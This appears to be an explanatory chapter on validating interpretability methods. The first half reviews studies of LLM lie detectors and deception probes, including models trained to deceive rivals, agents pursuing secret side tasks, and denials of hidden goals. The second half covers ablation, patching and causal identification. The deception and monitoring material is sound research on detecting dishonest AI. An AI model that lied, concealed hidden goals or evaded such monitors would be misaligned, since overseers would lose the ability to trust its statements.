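### Lie detectors and role-play

A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, although it says the opposite as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses such role-play to test whether lie detectors track the truth or the character's beliefs. The paper counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", meaning what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It includes only questions on which the default belief is correct.

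The dataset has 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question once as an assistant and once as one of 15 characters, for a total of 8,916 responses. Five characters are from the real world, such as an astrologer; five are from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts named the character without dictating its answers. A language model filtered the responses, and the first author then checked them by hand.

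The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one true answer and one false answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores the true one as more truthful, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = *P*(*s*<sub>true</sub> > *s*<sub>false</sub>) + ½ *P*(*s*<sub>true</sub> = *s*<sub>false</sub>).

Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. von Klinski and colleagues computed the score for each character and averaged the 15 results.

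When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But in that test every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only the character would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character prompt, as if the model had given both while playing the flat-earther. The score of a probe that Cooney and colleagues published in 2026 then fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

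This control attributes text to the model that it would not have produced, but that alone doesn't explain why Cooney and colleagues' probe performed so much worse. To check, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the one the model would not have produced, and the probe scored 0.991.

The table gives the Llama 3.3 70B results. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data, which the first column describes. The last three columns give results from further tests, explained below.

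| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
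| Role-play with an incentive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
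| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's text refers to eight earlier probes, but its tables list nine, probably because the second row is the team's own adaptation of the first.

### Setting truth against its companions

Under a character prompt, the true answer is also less likely, contradicts the character's beliefs, and disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to test these companion properties separately. Each dataset reverses the usual relationship between the true answer and one of these properties.

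In the likelihood test, the model is given a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model gives the wrong answer to the next question a higher probability than the right one in all 100 pairs. In the persona-belief test, a prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, an instruction requires the answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

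Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, seven of them at 0.17 or lower. A score of 0.07 means the probe ranked the true answer above the false one in only 7% of pairs. Because this order is almost completely reversed, the probe's readings still contain plenty of information about which answer is true. Flipping the probe would raise that score to 0.93, but it would also turn a good score on ordinary data into a bad one. The ninth probe scored 0.956 on compliance but has the same weakness, because it completely reversed the order on persona belief.

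Nor does a reversed order mean that a probe ignores truth. Suppose its score is

*s* = *a* × (1 if true) + *b* × (1 if compliant),

with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. On ordinary data, where true answers also comply, true answers score 4 and false ones 0. On the compliance test, the true answer scores 1 and the false one 3. The order reverses because compliance has more weight, although truth still contributes. To estimate both weights, a researcher needs all four combinations of true or false with compliant or non-compliant.

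Obeying a rule about brackets is also a narrow proxy for obeying a character prompt. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt has the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, yet it reaches 0.901 with the shared character prompt. If general sensitivity to compliance explained why probes fail on role-play, this probe should have failed too.

The team's own probe gets its advantage from its training data. The team trained it on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in affirmative and negated forms, and on questions paired with a prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to any question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled "true", although it goes against the prompt and is improbable. In a version that used only the cities and Spanish words,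 adding such questions raised the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore weak evidence for this probe, because von Klinski and colleagues built its training data to remove those confounds. The role-play results are more informative because the training data contain no characters. Even there, the probe had trouble with fiction. For the British wizard from the Harry Potter world, its shared-prompt score was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. One earlier probe also scored higher overall on Gemma 3, at 0.934 to its 0.900.

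One result from Gemma 4 remains unexplained. Cooney and colleagues' probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. The probe based on "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.257 and 0.001 on the first two tests but 0.916 on role-play. The three confounds don't cover everything that role-play changes, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are others. One candidate is the follow-up question that Cooney and colleagues' probe relies on. A model still speaking as a flat-earther may treat the round-Earth answer as the lie. The story about Nora wouldn't reveal this, because it describes a belief without asking the model to adopt it.

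### When the training labels coincide

Several researchers have found truth probes that score below chance on deceptive models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce this result, so a below-chance score is not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

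| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A researcher who trains a probe on those trials alone can call it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe, and the data fit both names equally well. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so every pair that is in the right order for one label is in the wrong order for the other:

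AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

A truth score of 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer score of 0.994.

Jayabahu obtained that 0.006, averaged over three training runs, from a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. Probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded from them. The mixed probes also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture. And because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may just be reading a copy retained in the activations. When another version of the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queues, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for that version.

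The matching labels don't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

More validation data of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe kept from another wording were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the kept probe scored 0.986. A researcher who retrained the probe for every prompt would see scores from 0.080 to 1.000 and might conclude that some prompts suppress the truth. With the kept probe, scores ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Keeping one probe isn't always better, though. When Jayabahu moved probes from the stated bit to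 the queue version, one fell to 0.282 where a retrained probe reached 1.000.

The remedy in both this study and von Klinski and colleagues' is to train on cases where the candidate properties disagree. For a lie detector, that requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

### False statements that deceive nobody

Discriminant tests can also keep the false statements but remove the deception. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on harmless falsehoods. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, the other on role-play. The model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal. The correct label was always "honest", but the probes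 marked 87% to 100% of these responses as deceptive.

The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased a liar's words, with a false alarm rate below 36%. Those tasks also repeat deceptive content, so the content alone can't explain the false alarms on recital. The low rate on another test, in which the model spoke as an alien visiting Earth, is less reassuring. In the paper's example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a probe that flags falsehoods would not flag the answer.

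The two studies label role-play in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statement as a lie because it misinforms the user, whatever the model's reason for giving it. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statement honest, since the character knows no better and the model isn't trying to fool anyone. The role-play probe raised false alarms on 96% of the peasant's answers, and the instruction probe on 4%. When von Klinski and colleagues tested their own reproductions of these probes, the role-play probe did better, scoring 0.819 against the instruction probe's 0.438 with a shared character prompt.

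The comparison rests on only one character in one study, and a false-alarm rate, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Still, the probe that looks better under one definition of a lie looks worse under the other. Before choosing the discriminant tests, a researcher has to decide whether the construct is a false statement, a statement the model would reject as an assistant, or an attempt to mislead. For example, sarcasm should trigger a detector of false statements but not a detector of deceptive intent.

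### Test data made to order

Natural examples of deception are rare and hard to label, so researchers usually create examples by telling a model to lie. This gives clean labels and matched pairs, but the instructed behaviour may have little in common with deception that arises naturally. The best test of this so far concerns a related problem, unfaithful reasoning, in which a model writes a chain of reasoning that didn't produce its answer.

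In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared two sets of constructed examples with reasoning that human annotators had judged. For the first set, they told models to justify a given answer to a mathematics problem. For the second, they asked again about problems the models had got wrong, this time hinting at the right answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

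The instructed examples were the cleanest, and probes separated them from genuine reasoning in all seven models tested. But those probes failed on the human-labelled examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average AUROC across layers was 0.431 when the model's answer was wrong and 0.557 when it was right, neither significantly better than chance. Probes trained on the messier hint examples reached 0.616 on the wrong answers, a modest but significant result. Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain this result, since a probe given only the questions scored 0.413.

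Hints did not always have an advantage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on hints for mathematics problems didn't transfer, though probes trained on hints for logic problems did in an exploratory test. The study does show that high accuracy on constructed examples is weak evidence that they resemble natural ones. A researcher can check the resemblance by testing the trained probe on even a small set of natural, independently labelled cases.

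In the human-labelled examples, unfaithfulness also had a companion, wrong answers, which made up 69% of the 340 examples that annotators judged unfaithful. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the automatic metrics designed for the purpose. To remove the companion's influence, Angdembay and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers separately. Among wrong answers, no automatic metric was detectably better than chance, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.679, compared with 0.830 among right answers.

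Splitting the data also helped explain why one popular metric tended to give the opposite of the intended result. The metric removes steps from the reasoning and counts the reasoning as more faithful if the answer changes a lot. In its intended direction, it scored 0.349 overall and 0.333 among right answers. A model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing, but a model that built its reasoning around a given answer may not. The metric therefore seems to measure how strongly the answer depends on the written text.

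This kind of split works for any companion that a researcher can record. If a lie detector's score falls to chance once all the answers are equally compliant, the detector was tracking compliance rather than lying. Researchers can't use the split if nobody recorded the companion, or if the property and its companion always vary together in the data.

### A detector for one purpose

A developer might reply that this matters little for a detector with a narrow use. A bank's customer-service model doesn't role-play a Ptolemaic astronomer, and a probe that catches its false statements about fees is useful even if it would misclassify sarcasm. Like Cronbach and Meehl's employer with the block test, the developer needs only accurate predictions in one setting, so the probe doesn't have to track lying in general.

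In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make a good case for setting aside intent and targeting only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Their training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources separates these falsehoods from several properties likely to accompany them. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies truthfully in some and falsely in others, whether its first answer was honest or deceptive. An earlier lie therefore does not predict whether the last reply is a lie. They also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length.

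They then used the probes to monitor agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task. On one set of tests, the best probe scored 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Steps that an agent took before it began the secret task count as innocent, even though the secret instructions were already in its prompt. This is a useful discriminant check, because a probe that detected only the instructions would raise false alarms on those steps.

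In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and the denial was true for one and false for the other. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. The visible text was identical, so cues in the wording can't explain the result. But the models' training differed, and the probe might be responding to the goal's familiarity to the model that has it, rather than to the false denial. Testing the probe on that model's honest admissions of the goal would separate the two explanations, because the goal would be equally familiar but the statement would be true.

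With this limited aim, a developer has fewer companions to rule out, but the ones that occur in the chosen setting still matter. A customer may ask the bank's model to repeat a rumour, translate a fraudulent letter or answer in a fixed format, so there is reason to include such requests in the tests. The setting may also change, because a model can drift into another character over a long conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which a prompt set the character, and they list this drift as a case still to study.

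A measure should be named only for what the evidence shows it detects. In one of their test environments, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask the agent specifically about a "hidden side task", because broader questions caused false alarms in long episodes. A probe that passes the test in that environment is a good side-task monitor. If it were called a lie detector, someone might use it on a chatbot, where its score might depend on the format of the answer.

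## Test whether the component causes the behaviour

A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so to test whether a component contributes to a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the component and measure the output. Suppose ablating a few attention heads makes a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. The heads may produce refusals, or the ablation may have damaged something else that refusing depends on. A study has internal validity to the extent that it rules out alternative explanations like the second.

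### Old threats in a frozen network

Campbell and Stanley listed eight things that people can mistake for the effect of a treatment. Their examples come from education, where pupils grow older, get tired and remember the first test. None of this happens in a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. The researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and change nothing else. But several of the eight problems still occur in another form.

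| Threat | In a study of pupils | In a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| History | Something else happens between the two measurements | Vanishes, unless a company updates the hosted model between runs |
| Maturation | Pupils grow older or more tired | Vanishes, but returns in comparisons of training checkpoints |
| Testing | The first test affects scores on the second | Vanishes between separate runs, but returns if both questions are in one conversation |
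| Instrumentation | The scorers or the measuring instrument change | Returns when the intervention affects the grader or probe |
| Regression to the mean | Pupils chosen for extreme scores move toward the average on a retest | Returns when the researcher picks the components with the largest effects |
| Selection | The groups differ from the start | Vanishes when a prompt serves as its own control, but returns in comparisons with random components |
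| Attrition | More pupils drop out of one group | Returns when the researcher discards unusable outputs |
| Selection–maturation interaction | The groups develop at different rates | Returns in comparisons of two models during training |

Instrumentation is a problem because researchers often use a language model to grade the outputs. If steering makes answers more hesitant, the grader may rate them as more honest even though their content is the same. Similarly, a probe fitted to normal activations may be inaccurate on altered ones.

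Regression to the mean affects any search for important components. In the earlier example, the scores for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had a reliability of 0.69, so a head that scores 0.20 above the average should score only about 0.14 above it on new prompts (0.69 × 0.20). This is another reason to set evaluation prompts aside before the search.

Selection bias is also a problem when a researcher compares the chosen heads with an equal number of random ones. The chosen heads may be in later layers or write larger vectors, so ablating them might harm performance on any task more. Random heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size, make a fairer comparison.

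Attrition can make an intervention appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions honestly and 40 dishonestly. After steering, 49 answers are honest, 21 are dishonest and 30 are gibberish. A researcher who discards the gibberish will report that honesty rose from 60% to 70% (49 of 70), although the number of honest answers fell and steering may not have made any dishonest answer honest.

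### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Mechanistic Validity defines the necessity of a component as the share of performance that the network loses without it:

necessity = (*f*<sub>full</sub> − *f*<sub>ablated</sub>) / *f*<sub>full</sub>,

where *f* is a task score, such as the model's preference for the right name. Sufficiency is the same ratio as a circuit's faithfulness:

sufficiency = *f*<sub>component alone</sub> / *f*<sub>full</sub>.

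Specificity, as before, is necessity for the target task divided by necessity for a related one.

A component's necessity is easy to misjudge when another component can do the same job. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the name "Mary", and the logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than the alternative's as long as at least one of the heads works.

| Heads working | Preference for "Mary" | Share lost |
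|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0% |
| Only B | 4 | 0% |
| Only A | 4 | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 100% |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the task instead required both heads, ablating either one would remove all 4 logits, and the two necessity scores would add up to 200%. Necessity scores are therefore not shares of credit. Ablating the heads together reveals how they combine:

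interaction = loss without A and B − loss without A − loss without B.

Subtracting the effects of ablating each head alone from the effect of ablating both gives 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 if the heads are redundant, 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 if the task needs both, and 0 if their contributions add. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test, but 487,344 groups of three. Larger models have too many combinations to test them all, so if ablating a component alone doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the component has no role.

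Researchers measure sufficiency either by running the circuit with everything else ablated or by restoring only the circuit's activations on a prompt where the behaviour has failed. According to Mechanistic Validity, restoration typically gives the higher score because the rest of the model is still intact. If a paper reports only "87% sufficient", readers can't tell which method the researchers used.

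Testing specificity helps distinguish a component that carries out the target computation from a bottleneck, which carries information for many computations and is necessary for all of them without carrying out any one in particular. The related task has to be close to the target, so an informative comparison for indirect object identification is subject-verb agreement rather than modular arithmetic. The framework's minimum ratio of 1 is very low. If ablating a head removes 60% of performance on indirect objects and 55% on agreement, the ratio is 1.09 and the head passes, although the result is better described as general damage than as evidence of an indirect-object head.

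A double dissociation is stronger evidence. In a double dissociation, ablating circuit A harms task X but not task Y, while ablating circuit B harms Y but not X, so neither result can be due to one task being more fragile. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3 — Specificity* describes the common failure as showing necessity without any control. In May 2026, the framework's developers knew of no published circuit paper that reported a ratio comparing the effect on the target task with the effect on a related task.

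A component that passes only some of these tests can still support a narrower claim. Mechanistic Validity suggests describing a component as "causally implicated, not localized" if it is necessary but not sufficient, and as "a capable route, not shown necessary" if it is sufficient but not necessary. The second description would suit head A or head B.

### Activations outside their normal range

Zero and average ablation can give later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation, so Mechanistic Validity recommends resample ablation, which replaces the head's value with its value on another input. The replacement value is realistic by itself, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not be.

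Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric case to prove that patching together natural coordinates can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose that all natural activations of some class lie within a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from the point (0, 1). The patched point, (1, 1), is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

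Grant and colleagues then measured the effect for three common methods: patching along the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. With each method, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed from each other. Some steering experiments change activations much more, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

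Leaving the normal range does not always matter. If the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a weight matrix *W*, and the displacement *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*,

and the layer's output is the same as before. The harmful case is a displacement that activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. That pathway may produce just the output the researcher predicted, so the experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis. It may also change behaviour on inputs that nobody tested.

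Whether a displacement is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A displacement can alter intermediate layers without changing the final output, which is harmful if the claim is about one of those layers but not if it is about the output. Grant and colleagues also trained a subspace patch with a penalty for moving activations outside their natural range. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought activations closer to natural ones without lowering the patch's accuracy. They regard this as a first step because the penalty reduces all displacements, not just the harmful ones.

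Ablating a head can also change the output indirectly, through normalisation. Transformers repeatedly rescale the activation vector to a standard size, so removing a head that contributed much of the vector's length makes the other contributions larger after rescaling. A researcher can check for this effect by repeating the ablation with the scaling factor fixed at its original value.

### Later components that compensate

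The redundant heads in the example both work all the time. In real models, a backup may do little until another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with damage.

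Researchers measure such self-repair by comparing the change in the output after a head is ablated with the head's direct contribution. If a head adds 2.0 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up for 1.5, or 75% of the head's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this measurement for every attention head in Pythia-1B, across a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, but the repair was incomplete. The averages cover only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

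This repair can come from reduced suppression as well as from backup components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small after researchers ablate the three heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. Two later heads that normally lower the copied name's logit account for 39% of the repair, because they have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. Other heads do act as backups. The copying heads normally reduce these backups' attention to the name, so after the ablation the backups attend to it more and raise its logit.

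An ablation effect therefore mixes the component's own contribution with the response of the rest of the network, as Hu and colleagues point out. Both numbers in the example are correct, but they measure different things. The head contributes 2.0 in normal operation, which a researcher can estimate by holding all later components at their original values. A developer who deleted the head would see an effect of 0.5. No fixed correction converts one number into the other, because the amount of repair varies between inputs.

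### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Researchers who suspect that a feature occupies a single direction can patch only that direction. If *v* is a vector of length 1, *h* the current activation and *h′* the activation from another input, the patched activation is

*h* + (*v · h′* − *v · h*)*v*.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching activations along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

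Their toy network receives a number *x*, turns it into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through *h*₃. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Now suppose the researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation for 5, along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching *h*₃ would have given the same output, but this patch left *h*₃ unchanged. The disconnected value differed between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to change the dormant value.

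To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction GPT-2 Small uses to represent which of the two names came first in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model predict the wrong name. They did this in two places after layer 8's attention heads: the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Earlier work had found no significant role for that MLP in the task.

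| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

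A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the MLP, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, and most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect later layers. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained. The MLP's 3,072 activations feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output.

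Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". One of their arguments is that the test for it would classify even the correct direction in the toy network as an illusion. When they removed the disconnected part of *h*₃ and patched the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect was lost.

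That result depends on the length of the vector. Removing the disconnected part shortens it to about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues patched with the short vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as in the formula above, gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes, contrary to their claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse. But the misleading direction also passes, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and both shortened vectors point along it. So we can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works.

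In general, they are right that natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a genuine representation may lie partly along those directions. So if removing the disconnected part weakens the effect, that doesn't prove the effect was an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in the toy network artificial, since rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

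Wu and colleagues also argue that finding a direction that switches only 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They routinely see much higher figures, such as 85% in a study of another model. They point out that the preference score can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 Small starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so halving its preference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues reply to this type of objection that several components usually contribute to a signal, and three with an effect of this size would switch the answer. A criticism of their second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other fact.

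The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues found accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. These results support the claim that patching the MLP direction weakens the model's preference, but not the claim that the MLP normally supplies the information about which name came first. If it did, replacing the whole MLP activation should have transferred that information. Two signals within the MLP could cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in many MLPs.

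### Validation and identification

Both teams had a validation metric, a score for what happened when they intervened. They disagreed about identification, which concerns why that score should leave only one causal answer. Lin and Liu argue that papers on neural networks often report the first as if it settled the second. They list the assumptions that each common method needs:

| Method | Typical evidence | Assumptions behind the causal claim |
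|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A patch changes the output | The chosen components include every causal pathway; the patch opens no dormant one; the score captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Steering with a feature changes the output | The learned directions are the network's own; they don't split into simpler features; each stands for one concept; together they include everything that affects the behaviour |
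| Causal abstraction (matching an algorithm's variables to activations) | Swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts | The match holds under intervention; the search found a real match and not an artefact of optimisation |
| Probing with ablation | Removing what the probe reads changes the behaviour | The information is in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept |

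In 2025, Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. They found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, and that features in the larger one could break down into combinations of simpler ones. Each result makes it hard to regard one autoencoder's features as the network's own.

Stronger causal claims require more assumptions. The claim that replacing this head's output lowered the score on these prompts requires almost none, because the researcher set the output directly. The claim that the model uses this head to find the name requires assuming that the replacement did not activate a normally dormant pathway. The claim that these 26 heads are the circuit also requires assuming that no other pathway matters.

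Lin and Liu checked whether papers state such assumptions. Of ten papers covering all four methods, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and three did so in part. The two papers that separated the two both aimed to criticise existing methods. None of the ten included a test that could have refuted its assumptions.

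They chose these papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. A second audit used two coders and 30 papers, and again found no section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The second audit therefore adds almost nothing to the first, in which the coder searched the main texts of ten papers and found none.

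The coders also disagreed often on two of the four questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a validation metric for them. The number of papers that made this substitution was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. When another coder recoded the papers, kappa with the earlier verdicts was even lower, at 0.08 and 0.25.

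The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, and number the assumptions. They also want authors to test or stress at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For the refusal heads, a researcher might state the assumption that the ablation opens no dormant pathway and compare the altered activations with natural ones. If they differ greatly, the researcher can claim only the effect of that particular ablation. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could meet such a requirement with boilerplate. Reviewers would therefore have to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false.

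### When several explanations fit

Stating the assumptions may show that more than one explanation fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for this. Underspecification means that the data are too weak to distinguish between explanations, as when several different probes fit the same labels. It mainly affects methods that predict, and the remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for example by limiting a probe's flexibility. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, like heads A and B. It mainly affects causal methods, and the remedy is to use a wider range of interventions. Narrowing the range can't help, because every explanation that fitted before will still fit.

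In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many circuits could explain one network's behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer on every input when run alone.

They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Many neurons allow more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron whose activation is the sum of the inputs can have a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

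Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit still left several possible explanations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other formulas. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

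These counts need some care because they treat the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations, and because the circuit test is lenient. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, and a circuit passes if its final answers are right. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion, under which an explanation must also include a causal reason for leaving components out. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which performs many tasks, may be more constrained than these networks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many valid circuits, including 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

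A pragmatist can reply that we don't need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if equivalent explanations all predict what the model will do and show how to change it, a developer can use any of them. Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds. This answer is enough for most practical users, but not for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually runs.

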